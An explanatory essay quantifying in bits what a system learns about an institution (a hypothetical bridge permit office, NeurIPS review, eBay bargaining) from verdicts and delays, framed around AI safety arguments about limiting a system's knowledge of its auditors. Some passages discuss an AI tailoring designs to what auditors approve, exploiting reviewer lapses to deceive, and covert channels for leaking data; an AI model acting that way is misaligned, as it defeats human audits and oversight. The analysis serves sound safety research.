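# How much a system can learn about institutions from approvals, delays and rejections

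## Verdicts as a source of information about the institution that gives them

When someone sends a design or an order to a regulator, firm or market, the approval, rejection or delay that follows usually gives the sender a little evidence about how the institution decides. Information theory measures this evidence in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The amount matters when someone wants to limit what the sender learns. The leading case is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has to submit its work to somebody, but whose designers want it to know its technical field well and to know little about people or organisations.

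### The permit office

Suppose a system submits designs for small road bridges to a permit office and sees only the approvals, the rejections and the dates they arrive. The office always has five of the system's files under review, opening a new one as soon as it closes another. It approves 80% of the files. An approval takes one month and a rejection takes two, so the average file takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 months. The office therefore gives 50 verdicts a year, 40 approvals and 10 rejections.

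A verdict is the office's answer to one submission (called a query in learning theory). The transcript is everything the system has seen: its submissions, the verdicts and the waiting times. The office's decision rule determines what it does with each possible bridge, and the system does not know this rule.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, use nearly the same model. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that acts, receives observations and accumulates a history of both. The paper treats the environment as a random quantity because the designer does not know which environment the agent will face. Here the submissions are the actions, the dated verdicts are the observations and the office is the unknown environment. The paper also cites the maxim "information first, then computation"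 from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. It means finding out what is possible before asking how to do it.

### Entropy, mutual information, capacity and leakage

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured uncertainty by a quantity called entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. Say the permit office has an unpublished limit on how far a bridge may span without a central pier, and the system assigns equal probability to 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 metres. The entropy of the limit is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

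Now the system submits a 24-metre bridge that is sound in every other respect. The office will approve it under four of the five possible limits. Mutual information is the uncertainty that the verdict removes on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here X is the limit, Y is the verdict, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the limit that remains after the verdict. A rejection has probability 0.2 and leaves no uncertainty, because it means the limit is 20 metres. An approval has probability 0.8 and leaves four equally likely limits, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The verdict therefore reduces the uncertainty from 2.32 bits to an average of 1.6, which means it provides 0.72 bits of information on average.

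This assumes an office that never errs. Shannon calculated how errors reduce the information received, using the example of a channel that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in a hundred. The rate is 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong, and that uncertainty removes 0.081 bits of information per symbol. If half the symbols are wrong, the rate is zero, even though the other half are right by chance. Similarly, the system would learn nothing about bridge limits from a permit office that decided each file by tossing a coin, however long the transcript grew.

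Capacity is the most that a channel can carry, whatever anyone sends through it:

C = max I(X;Y)

A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry per use, across all ways of choosing the input. Shannon's noisy channel has a capacity of 0.919 bits per symbol. An error-free office with two possible verdicts has a capacity of 1 bit per verdict, which it reaches only when approvals and rejections are equally common. Capacity per month also depends on the waiting times.

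Leakage applies mutual information to the whole record:

L = I(institution; transcript)

After the 24-metre bridge, the leakage is 0.72 bits. Two more well-chosen spans could bring it to 2.32 bits, the maximum, because the system would then know the limit. A real office has other hidden properties, such as a reviewer's distrust of unfamiliar steel, and each adds to the information that could leak. The leakage also depends on the prior, the probabilities the system starts with. A system that already knew the limit was either 25 or 30 metres would have learned nothing from the 24-metre bridge.

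### What intelligence can and cannot add

A cleverer system might seem able to get more out of the same 50 verdicts. The data-processing inequality sets the limit on that. Let X be the institution, Y the transcript, and Z any conclusion that the system draws from the transcript alone. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a short proof for the case where Z is calculated from Y. Anyone who has the transcript Y can already calculate Z, so adding Z to Y adds no information about X. Keeping only Z can't reduce the uncertainty about X and may increase it. Xie states the result in lecture slides for a Duke University course: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

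Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani proves in the same lecture, gives a minimum error rate based on the remaining uncertainty, H(X|Y). If a guesser picks among n candidates and errs with probability e, then H₂(e) + e log₂(n − 1) ≥ H(X|Y), where H₂ is the entropy of a two-way outcome. With five candidate limits and 1.6 bits remaining, every guesser must be wrong at least 34% of the time. Even the best guesser is wrong 60% of the time, because it is right after a rejection but has to pick one of four limits after an approval.

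The inequality covers only what the system learns from the transcript. A system that has read the national bridge code, an interview with the head of the office or ten thousand decisions from neighbouring towns knows things about the office that can't be measured by counting verdicts. A system that understands concrete can also work out the span limit before it submits anything, if the limit follows from how concrete sags.

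Shannon's quantities also assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, object that no such observer exists. They give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages already contain the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, but a reader who cannot break the cipher can predict nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to the prediction methods that an observer can run, and show that processing, such as decryption, can increase it.

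Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* using AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from the rules alone and reached superhuman strength. Because the rules are short, classical theory implies that the program learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues consider this plainly wrong and propose a new measure, epiplexity, of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

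Neither paper raises the limit on what a system can learn about the permit office from the transcript. A bridge-designing system could work out a great deal of engineering from the laws of mechanics, as AlphaZero worked out strategy, but it could not work out the office's habits where they do not follow from mechanics. More computing helps a system extract more of what the transcript contains, but the inequality holds however much computing it has. A system may also learn far less than the limit allows. Finzi and colleagues discuss pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret key into a long sequence that looks random. If the office used one to pick files for stricter review, a long transcript might contain enough information, in Shannon's sense, to determine the key, while every practical observer saw only noise.

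### Willing senders, unwitting sources and learners who choose

Asking how much an institution reveals through its verdicts may mean asking how much information a sender could deliberately convey through them, how much the institution reveals unintentionally, or how many submissions a learner needs.

Computer security first studied senders that leak information deliberately. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot report back to its owner. The program could hide data in its bill, because the owner must get a copy and even a strict format leaves room for "a few bits or tens of bits". It could also vary the load on the machine, which a second program could observe. Lampson called routes like the load covert channels, because nobody intended them for passing information,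 and classed the bill as a legitimate channel. A permit verdict is more like the bill, because the office has to send it and it can carry more information than the decision itself. Lampson also observed that blocking every such route may take a lot of resources, and that a customer who can accept some leakage may need fewer to limit the routes' capacity instead.

*Time Protection* (2018), a paper on operating systems, distinguishes covert channels, in which two parties collude, from side channels, in which a sender unwittingly leaks information through normal operation. Collusion makes the covert channel the worst case for bandwidth, so *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) treats its capacity as an upper bound on that of a side channel using the same mechanism.

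The permit office is an unwitting sender. Reaching capacity requires someone to choose the inputs with the receiver in mind. In *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), Millen assigns that job to a Trojan horse, a hostile program planted inside the computer. No official at the permit office chooses verdicts to reveal the decision rule to the system. Capacity is therefore an upper limit on the leakage but a poor estimate of it.

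Millen's example shows how an observer can learn far less than the maximum. A machine has two states, any user's command flips it from one to the other, and an observer sees only the current state. If everyone else is silent, the observer learns one bit, which is whether a given user sent an odd or an even number of commands, but if the number of commands from the others is equally likely to be odd or even, the observer learns nothing. Other influences on the permit office, such as a budget deadline or a rush of other applicants, can hide its decision rule in the same way.

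Capacity is the maximum of mutual information, so it caps leakage as defined above, but not every measure of what an observer gains. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) rejects the argument that capacity must be pessimistic because it assumes a cooperative sender. Capacity counts only messages that a receiver can reconstruct reliably, and a spy may need only a better guess. Maximal leakage, the alternative measure, is based on the factor by which an observation can raise the chance of guessing a secret. If a verdict correctly reflects a hidden yes-or-no fact about the office three times in four, the capacity is only 0.19 bits. But the chance of guessing the fact rises from 50% to 75%, a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 bits on a logarithmic scale. According to *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020), the ratio between the two measures can be arbitrarily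 large, and which is more accurate in practice is an open question. For a verdict with two possible values, the disagreement is fairly small, because one such verdict can at most double the chance of a right guess, or 1 bit.

Query complexity is the number of submissions needed to learn a rule to a stated accuracy when the learner chooses what to submit. The span limit shows how much the three answers can differ. An official trying to tell the system something could convey up to 1 bit with each verdict. A system that submitted the same 24-metre bridge all year would get 0.72 bits from the first verdict and nothing from the other 49. A system that chose its spans well would need at most three submissions to learn which of the five limits applied, and counting arguments extend that reasoning to more complex rules.

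### Why anyone wants the number

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue for AI systems that do not model people, as a way to make artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) safer. They define a human model as one that a system learns from what people say they want, how they behave or what they approve. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge, such as approving something with limited time and evidence, and say that human models capture the procedures.

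Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument concerns audits. In their example, a system designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its makers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good and come with persuasive supporting evidence. If the system has a detailed model of transit but no model of people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a model of what people approve, it may have fitted the design to that model, so human approval is weaker evidence that the design is good. They argue that a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditing process, which makes the audit less independent. They compare the system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

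Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. When auditors reject a flawed design and its makers repair it, each round favours versions whose flaws the auditors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimises against its own model of human judgement. A permit office exerts the weaker pressure, from outside, until the system starts to learn from its verdicts, after which the pressure arises inside the system.

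The second argument concerns bugs, since a team with a correct theory of safe AI might still implement it wrongly. Kumar and Garrabrant hold that the damage is likely to be smaller if the mutual information between the system's knowledge and human preferences is low. In their toy example, an objective has its sign reversed, which does less harm if the objective concerns puzzles than if it concerns something people care about. They add that a system with a good psychological model of people can more easily manipulate them or hide from them, and that a system that accurately encodes human values gives outsiders something to threaten.

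Kumar and Garrabrant raise several difficulties with their own case and do not present it as decisive. Even tasks that seem neutral "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". A transit network is for human passengers, and puzzles carry traces of whoever set them. The harder problem is making the system useful. People learn what to ask of a system largely by letting it draw on human preferences. Without that source, somebody must specify each useful task exactly and without reference to people, and they do not know how to do this in complex domains. Even if a system mastered theorem proving, it would still be unclear how to get from theorems to a better future.

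*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, a post of June 2021, is more sceptical. It treats some leakage as inevitable, because human artefacts reveal how humans reason, and expresses dislike for any safety method that relies on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner. It allows that moderate leakage might be fine. Counting bits could help to settle how much is moderate, but a difficulty with this came up in the comments. Mutual information is an average over the ways things might have been, and nobody can rerun a system's training in worlds where humans are different. The approach of Lu and colleagues gets round this by letting the probabilities express the designer's uncertainty about an environment that exists only once, so every figure for leakage depends on the designer's prior.

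Kumar and Garrabrant write about models of humans, but their argument about audits extends easily to institutions. One of their examples of a human model is an accurate predictor of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes, and a system that has learned the decision rule of the permit office that audits its bridges has something very similar. Their argument about bugs extends less easily. Knowing that the office's limit is 25 metres would do little to help a faulty system deceive anyone, but knowing that tired reviewers skip the drainage calculations might help it quite a lot. The system can learn both facts from the same approvals and rejections, and a count of the total bits learned does not distinguish them.

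## How many bits an approval or a rejection carries

The less predictable a verdict is, the more it can teach. If the system gives a submission probability p of approval, the entropy of the verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An approval or a rejection carries at most H(p) bits about the office on average, however complicated the office's rule is, because a verdict can't remove more uncertainty about the office than there was about the verdict itself.

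| Approval probability | Average bits per verdict | Surprise of an approval | Surprise of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.07 | 4.32 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.64 |

The permit office approves 80% of its files, so each verdict carries at most 0.72 bits on average, and its 50 verdicts a year carry at most 36 bits. Waiting times and written reasons can add to that.

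The figure of 36 bits also depends on the system being unable to tell which files are more likely to be rejected. Suppose it can see that half of its files have a 95% chance of approval and the other half 65%. The average is still 80%, but the maximum drops to 0.61 bits per verdict, or 30.5 bits a year. Any such foreknowledge lowers the total because the system already has some of the information the verdicts would provide.

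An office could convey more information by choosing among more than two options. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves that choosing one of N fixed candidates communicates at most log₂ N bits. If the office picked one of eight designs in a competition, its choice could convey up to 3 bits.

### Rare rejections

The last two columns of the table give the surprise of a single event, which is −log₂ of its probability. Entropy is the average of these surprises, weighted by how often each event happens. At a 95% approval rate, a rejection has 4.32 bits of surprise and an approval has 0.07, but only one verdict in twenty is a rejection, so the average is 0.29 bits. In an ordinary year at the permit office, the 10 rejections account for 23 of the 36 bits and the 40 approvals for the other 13.

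Predictable answers each carry little information, but it accumulates. The slides for *ORIE 4742*, a university course on information theory and machine learning, show this with a game in which one player hides a submarine in one of 64 squares and the other fires at one square per turn. The first miss gives only 0.02 bits, but after 32 misses the shooter has ruled out half the board and gained one bit. In the example, the 49th shot hits, adding 4 bits to the 2 gained from the misses, for the total of 6 needed to identify one square in 64. A system that gets only approvals also learns slowly, by ruling out the stricter rules that would have produced a rejection.

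Every answer in the submarine game is true. If an office rejected 5% of its files by lottery, each rejection would also carry 4.32 bits of surprise, but an observer would learn nothing from it about the office's rule.

### Subtracting the noise

To find what remains after such accidents, it helps to use a second form of mutual information that Shannon derived, the amount received less the part that is due to noise. For the permit office,

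I = H(Y) − H(Y | rule, submission)

The second term measures how unpredictable the verdict Y would still be to somebody who knew both the rule and the file.

Suppose clerical mistakes reverse 10% of verdicts at random, approvals and rejections alike. The noise is H(0.1) = 0.47 bits per verdict, so each verdict carries at most 0.53 bits about the rule, and only when approvals and rejections are equally common. At the permit office's 80% approval rate, each verdict carries 0.72 − 0.47 = 0.25 bits, so a year of verdicts carries 13 bits instead of 36.

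Many offices err mostly in one direction. A cautious office may sometimes refuse a good design but never pass a bad one. Information theorists call this pattern a Z-channel, after the shape of its diagram. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, set out the formula, which they credit to Golomb. If u is the share of submitted designs that meet the rule and r is the chance that the office refuses such a design anyway, then

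I = H(u(1 − r)) − u H(r)

When r is 20%, meaning that one in five designs that meet the rule is wrongly rejected, a worked solution from the University of Colorado gives a maximum of 0.618 bits per verdict. That maximum occurs when 43.6% of designs meet the rule. If 20% of all verdicts were reversed instead, the maximum would be 0.28 bits. One-sided errors lose less information because an approval still proves that the design met the rule, and only the rejections are in doubt.

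At the same approval rate, the permit office's verdicts can carry different amounts of information, depending on how often it wrongly refuses good designs. If it refuses one good design in ten and approves 80% of files overall, 89% of the files must have met the rule, and each verdict carries 0.31 bits. If it refuses one good design in five and still approves 80%, every file met the rule. All ten rejections in the year were then mistakes, and the verdicts carry no information about the rule. An observer who saw only the approval rate couldn't tell this office from one that makes no errors.

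### Two committees, the same papers

Few institutions measure the noise in their own decisions, but NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has done so twice. In 2014 and 2021, it sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report the first experiment, which they ran as chairs of the conference, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. In 2021, the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

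The rate at which committees disagree limits how many bits a verdict can carry about the standard they share. If a randomly drawn committee accepts a paper with probability a, two such committees disagree about it with probability 2a(1 − a). The noise in one verdict is H(a), which is at least 4a(1 − a) bits. The average noise is therefore at least twice the disagreement rate, so a verdict can reveal at most its entropy across all papers minus twice that rate.

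| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Entropy of one verdict, in bits | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Least possible noise | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Most a verdict can reveal about the shared standard | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Information one verdict gives about the other | 0.07 | 0.08 |

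The last row is a lower bound. One committee's verdict can predict the other's only through features of the paper that both respond to, so a verdict must carry at least as much information about the paper as it does about the other verdict. The actual figure is between 0.07 and 0.31 bits per verdict. A simple model, in which each paper either meets the standard or does not and each committee errs equally often in both directions, gives 0.21 bits in both years. A permit office this noisy that issued 50 verdicts a year would reveal between 4 and 16 bits a year, or about 10 under the simple model.

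The 2014 sample is small, and the 2021 count includes 118 papers whose authors withdrew both copies, which slightly inflates the agreement. Excluding those papers narrows the 2021 range to 0.07–0.30 bits. An office that checks spans against a written code is probably more consistent than a conference that judges novelty, so these figures are better read as an example of a noisy institution than a typical one.

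Highly selective verdicts can be mostly noise. In 2021 each of the two sets of committees picked about 3% of the papers for a talk or a special mention, so each pick carried about 5 bits of surprise. One set chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three.

Some of the noise comes from close calls. Area chairs, who recommended the decisions, could mark a paper as one that might move up or down a category. If neighbouring decisions on such papers count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%. Much of the rest is personal taste. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a statistical model to about 6,000 review scores and found that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation came from individual reviewers' own opinions.

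Differences in reviewers' taste look like noise only when a system can't tell who made each decision. If the permit office's letters carry the reviewer's initials, the system can learn each reviewer's preferences separately and predict some of the variation that had looked random.

Cortes and Lawrence also warn that consistent decisions aren't necessarily correct. Two committees that accepted papers based on the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Their decisions would be free of noise and provide a lot of information, but only about the committees.

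### The bridge or the office

When the permit office rejects a bridge, the system may learn that the bridge would have failed or that the office dislikes its form. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total between them:

I(Y; D, R) = I(Y; D) + I(Y; R | D)

D is whether the design is sound, and R is the office's attitude to the design's form. The first term is how much the verdict reveals about whether the design is sound. The second is how much someone who already knows whether the design is sound can learn from the verdict about the office's attitude.

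If an office makes no mistakes, it rejects every unsound bridge and every form it dislikes. If these two problems are independent and the office approves 80% of files overall, how a decision's information divides between the bridge and the form depends on how sure the system was that its bridge was sound.

| System's confidence that the bridge is sound | Chance that the office dislikes the form | Bits about the bridge | Bits about the office | Office's share |
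|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.72 | 0 | 0% |
| 85% | 6% | 0.45 | 0.27 | 38% |
| 90% | 11% | 0.27 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.12 | 0.60 | 83% |
| 100% | 20% | 0 | 0.72 | 100% |

If a system is an excellent engineer, it knows when its bridge design is sound, so a rejection of that design can only be about the reviewing office. A mediocre engineer blames its own work for every rejection and learns about bridges instead. This makes it hard to build a system that is strong in its technical field but ignorant of institutions, because its technical strength lets it interpret the rejections.

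Engineering knowledge gained after a verdict can also increase what the verdict reveals about the office. In the 90% row, the verdict alone gives 0.31 bits about the office, less than the 0.45 in the table, because a rejection might be due to a flaw in the bridge. If the system later runs a simulation that settles whether the bridge was sound, the old verdict then gives 0.45 bits on average, without any further contact with the office.

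A better engineer would also submit better bridges. If the system in the 90% row stopped submitting unsound ones, its approval rate would rise from 80% to 89%. The total information per verdict would fall from 0.72 to 0.50 bits, but all of it would be about the office. A system can therefore learn more about the institution from each verdict even as its approval rate rises.

The figures for the office apply only to the first verdict on a given form, so they can't be multiplied by 50. The soundness of each new bridge is a separate question, but the office's dislike of arches is a single fact, and once the system has learned it, further rejected arches add nothing.

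### Pass or fail in reinforcement learning

Developers of large language models have argued over the same arithmetic. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text and then receives the correct one. In reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks such as programming, it writes a long solution and often receives only a pass or a fail, which carries at most H(p) bits at a pass rate of p.

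Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that pretraining provides at most 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token reasoning task yields less than 1 bit in total, and the longest tasks may need a million tokens to yield as much. The essay concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. It stresses that these figures are upper limits and that some bits are worth more than others, since whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task and the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely is.

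If the feedback is this sparse, a small addition to a model should be enough to store what it learns. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this on mathematics. The training run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, and supplied at most one bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits in total. Training an add-on of 3 million adjustable numbers worked as well as retraining all 8 billion in the model itself.

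In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by adjusting 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits, using pass-or-fail results. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83%. They argue that this is because a worked solution contains a great deal of information but doesn't show which parts matter, whereas a pass or fail gives information only about success. They note that the model family may have met similar problems in pretraining, so the model may have Learned less from this training than the gain suggests.

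The prediction that a system learns most from a 50% pass rate also has some experimental support. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, had models attempt each programming task eight times. When a model mostly failed a task, they restarted it partway through one of its successful attempts, and when it mostly passed, they restarted it partway through a failed one. Training reached the earlier method's best results 2.01 times as fast for one model and 1.55 times as fast for another. The speedup can't be attributed to entropy alone, because three other measures of the training signal also peak at 50%, and replaying old work saved some computing time by itself.

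*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that reinforcement learning works despite the low bit count because the few bits all concern the goal, while most of what pretraining offers is noise for any one task. The gains are sometimes large after as few as ten training steps. Pass-or-fail feedback is enough only for a model that is already close to the goal, since teaching a model language from scratch this way would take far too many bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* makes the compatible point that when picking the best of several training runs, a few bits of selection can correspond to a large difference in score.

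The comparison with the permit office holds for the value of each bit but not for the number of bits available. Developers can choose tasks that a model passes half the time, whereas an applicant who wants permits has every reason to push its approval rate towards 100%, where verdicts carry the least information. Developers can also repeat the exercise easily. In the run by Morris and colleagues, the model went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem on each pass. That produced 90,000 verdicts, as many as the permit office would issue in 1,800 years.

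## What the length of a wait reveals

A system whose designs nearly all pass learns little from another approval, but it may learn something from how long the approval took. In the permit-office example, approvals take one month and rejections two. If every file took exactly that long, the system would learn nothing from the wait beyond the verdict, though it could infer a rejection early, after a month without an approval. Waiting times add information when they differ among files with the same verdict, so from here on the one month and two months are averages.

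If R is some hidden property of the office, the waiting time T gives I(R; T | Y) bits of information about R beyond what the verdict Y gives, by the chain rule for mutual information.

### Why close decisions take longer

Psychologists and economists often explain decision times with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual accumulation of evidence. For a reviewer with a bridge design, it works like this:

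1. The reviewer starts with the evidence balanced at zero. As the reviewer studies the file, the balance moves according to E(t) = rt + B(t). The drift r is the strength of the reviewer's preference, positive for approval and negative for rejection. B(t) is random fluctuation, such as a passing doubt or a misread drawing.
2. The reviewer approves the design if the balance reaches an upper barrier, +a, and rejects it if the balance reaches a lower barrier, −a. A cautious reviewer has a high barrier and therefore decides more slowly and more consistently.
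3. The wait is the time taken to reach a barrier plus "non-decision time", which covers everything else, such as the days before the reviewer opens the file.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this model to study how much a learner gains from seeing decision times. With a barrier of 1 and no other delays, it gives

P(approval) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r))

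mean time = tanh(r) / r

The mean time is 1 when r is zero. The function tanh(r) approaches 1 as r grows, so for strong preferences the mean time is roughly 1/r.

| Strength of preference (r) | Approval probability | Mean time | Verdict's share of the information about r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 55% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 15% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 3% |

Between r = 2 and r = 3, the approval probability hardly changes, but the mean time falls by almost a third. In the last column, information means the precision that one decision adds to an estimate of r. All of it comes from the verdict near indifference, but nearly all of it comes from the time when approval is almost certain.

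Suppose a system is used to determine whether an office favours its designs with strength 2 or strength 3, and the truth is 2. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about 340 verdicts on average, or nearly seven years' worth from the permit office. If the system also used the waiting times, it would need only about 29 verdicts. A single wait would be weak evidence, because at r = 2 the waits have a standard deviation of 0.32, about twice the gap between the mean waits for the two strengths.

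In this version of the model, approvals and rejections take equally long on average for files with the same r. Rejections can still take longer overall if the office's files differ in r. If 60% of the permit office's files are clear cases with r = 3 and 40% are toss-ups with r = 0, the office approves 80% of all files. Almost all the rejections are toss-ups, which take longer to decide, so rejections take twice as long as approvals on average. If one unit of time is two months, these results match the permit office's figures.

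In this version of the office, an approval that arrives after half a month has a 91% chance of being a clear case. The chance is 76% after one month, 25% after two, and 3% after three. On average, the wait for an approval gives 0.26 bits of information about which kind of file it was, so 40 approvals a year would add about 11 bits. That is close to a best case, since all the waiting time in this office is deliberation.

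### Estimating preferences from choices and times

In preference learning, where systems infer what people want from their choices, response times can add information that the choices lack. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop that shows customers products one at a time. Customers skip nearly everything, so the skips alone reveal little about which products they dislike most. A quick skip suggests strong dislike, while a slow one suggests the customer was tempted. In the paper's tests, response times improved the estimates when preferences were strong but added little when they were weak.

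Sawarni and colleagues find that when a learner uses choices alone, its estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, meaning the strength of the preferences it is trying to measure. The learner needs variation in verdicts to tell one strength from another, and the variance of a verdict shrinks by a factor of about seven for each extra unit of r. Adding times removes the exponential growth, because the mean time shrinks only in proportion to 1/r. The method uses the fact that r equals the average verdict divided by the average time, if an approval counts as +1 and a rejection as −1. At r = 2, for example, the average verdict is 0.964 and the average time is 0.482.

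The expected time for each choice is hard to estimate, so Sawarni and colleagues start with rough estimates of the preferences and times. They then refit the preferences using a formula in which small errors in the rough estimates largely cancel out. In tests on invented preferences and on a dataset of about 500,000 computer-generated images, this method did better than learning from choices alone. A simulation of the drift-diffusion model produced both the choices and the times, so the tests confirm the mathematics but can't show whether people behave as the model predicts.

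*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) provides some evidence from an experiment in which people made real choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The model was fitted to 100 choices by each person and predicted 40 more with an average error rate of 6%. A model fitted to both choices and response times predicted better than one fitted to choices alone.

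Choices are also ambiguous when they come from people with differing preferences. Suppose that in one office every reviewer favours a design with strength 0.69, while in another, half the reviewers favour it with strength 3 and half with strength 0.21. Both offices approve the design 80% of the time, even though the average strength in the second is 1.60. Anonymous verdicts on this design could not distinguish the two offices, however many were collected, but waiting times could, because the mean wait is 0.87 in the first office and 0.66 in the second.

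Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a learner can't identify the average preference of a mixed population from choices alone, even with unlimited data. It can if it also has response times, even when each person makes only one choice and remains anonymous. The improvement was small on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between earlier and later payments. The estimated preferences had a similarity to the target of about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them, where 1 is a perfect match.

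The proof assumes that every reviewer has the same barrier, which is probably false in real offices because some reviewers are more careful than others. A design with r = 2 and a reviewer whose barrier is 1 produces the same mean time as a design with r = 3 and a reviewer whose barrier is 1.45. Their approval rates are 98.2% and 99.98%, so a system would need a great many verdicts to tell them apart.

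### Hesitation in bargaining

Bargaining experiments test whether people can learn anything from a slow rejection. In *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2023) gave each buyer a secret value between 0 and 100 for a voucher. A seller named a price, and the buyer had 11 seconds to accept or reject it. After a rejection, the seller could make one more offer, but with both sides' gains cut by 20%. Buyers rejected a price of 40 more slowly if the voucher was worth 60 to them than if it was worth 50, because they were giving up more.

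In one version, with 66 participants, sellers saw in writing how long buyers from an earlier round had taken to reject a first offer, then made them a second one. Those buyers had not known that anyone would see their times. The sellers asked slow buyers for more, and they earned 14.1 units per rejected first offer, compared with 11.6 when they had not seen the times. In a live version with 90 participants, sellers who could watch the delay ignored it in the first half of the session. They used it in the second half, and buyers who knew that the seller was watching sped up. Their times still reflected what the voucher was worth to them. Deciding faster leads to more mistakes, which limits how much a buyer can hide by speeding up.

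*The Value of Response Time Information in Supply Chain Bargaining* (Chen, Zhao and Thonemann, 2023) reports a similar result with several rounds of offers. A retailer proposed wholesale prices to a supplier, who knew its own production costs and could accept or reject. Retailers who could see the supplier's response times opened with lower proposals and ended up with lower prices. Their average profits rose and the suppliers' fell. The retailer is in much the same position as an applicant who knows what it submitted and wants to find the other side's limit.

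Laboratory decisions take seconds, but eBay sellers had 48 hours to answer an offer. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich, 2025) analysed 1.02 million of these exchanges. As offers rose from 0% to 70% of the list price, the median time to reject them rose from 1.3 to 1.8 hours. As offers rose from 20% to 100%, the median time to accept them fell from 2 hours to 0.8. After a slow rejection, sellers were more likely to accept the buyer's second offer, even after adjusting for its size, so a slow rejection did mark an offer that had come close to being accepted.

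Buyers did not act on the information in the delay. In every product category, they were less likely to make a second offer after a slow rejection than after a fast one. Cotet and colleagues tested whether impatient buyers were moving to other sellers, paying the full price or losing interest in impulse purchases, and found no good support for any of these explanations. Buyers either missed the information in the transcript or had reasons to act against it.

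To check that the offers caused the delays, Cotet and colleagues also made 3,586 offers of their own on trading cards. Sellers accepted better offers significantly faster. They also rejected better offers more slowly, by almost the same amount as in the larger dataset, but with only 644 rejections this difference was not statistically significant.

Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, interpret delay on eBay in almost the opposite way, as a sign of a strong bargaining position. A seller who values an item highly gains less from a quick sale and so can wait longer. To separate the effect of delay from the effects of the item and the buyer, they used how long the same person had delayed in an earlier negotiation with someone else over a different item. Doubling the seller's average delay of 5.4 hours made the buyer 6.3% less likely to make a counteroffer and cut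 the chance of a sale by 4.4%. The results are consistent with deliberate delay but don't establish it.

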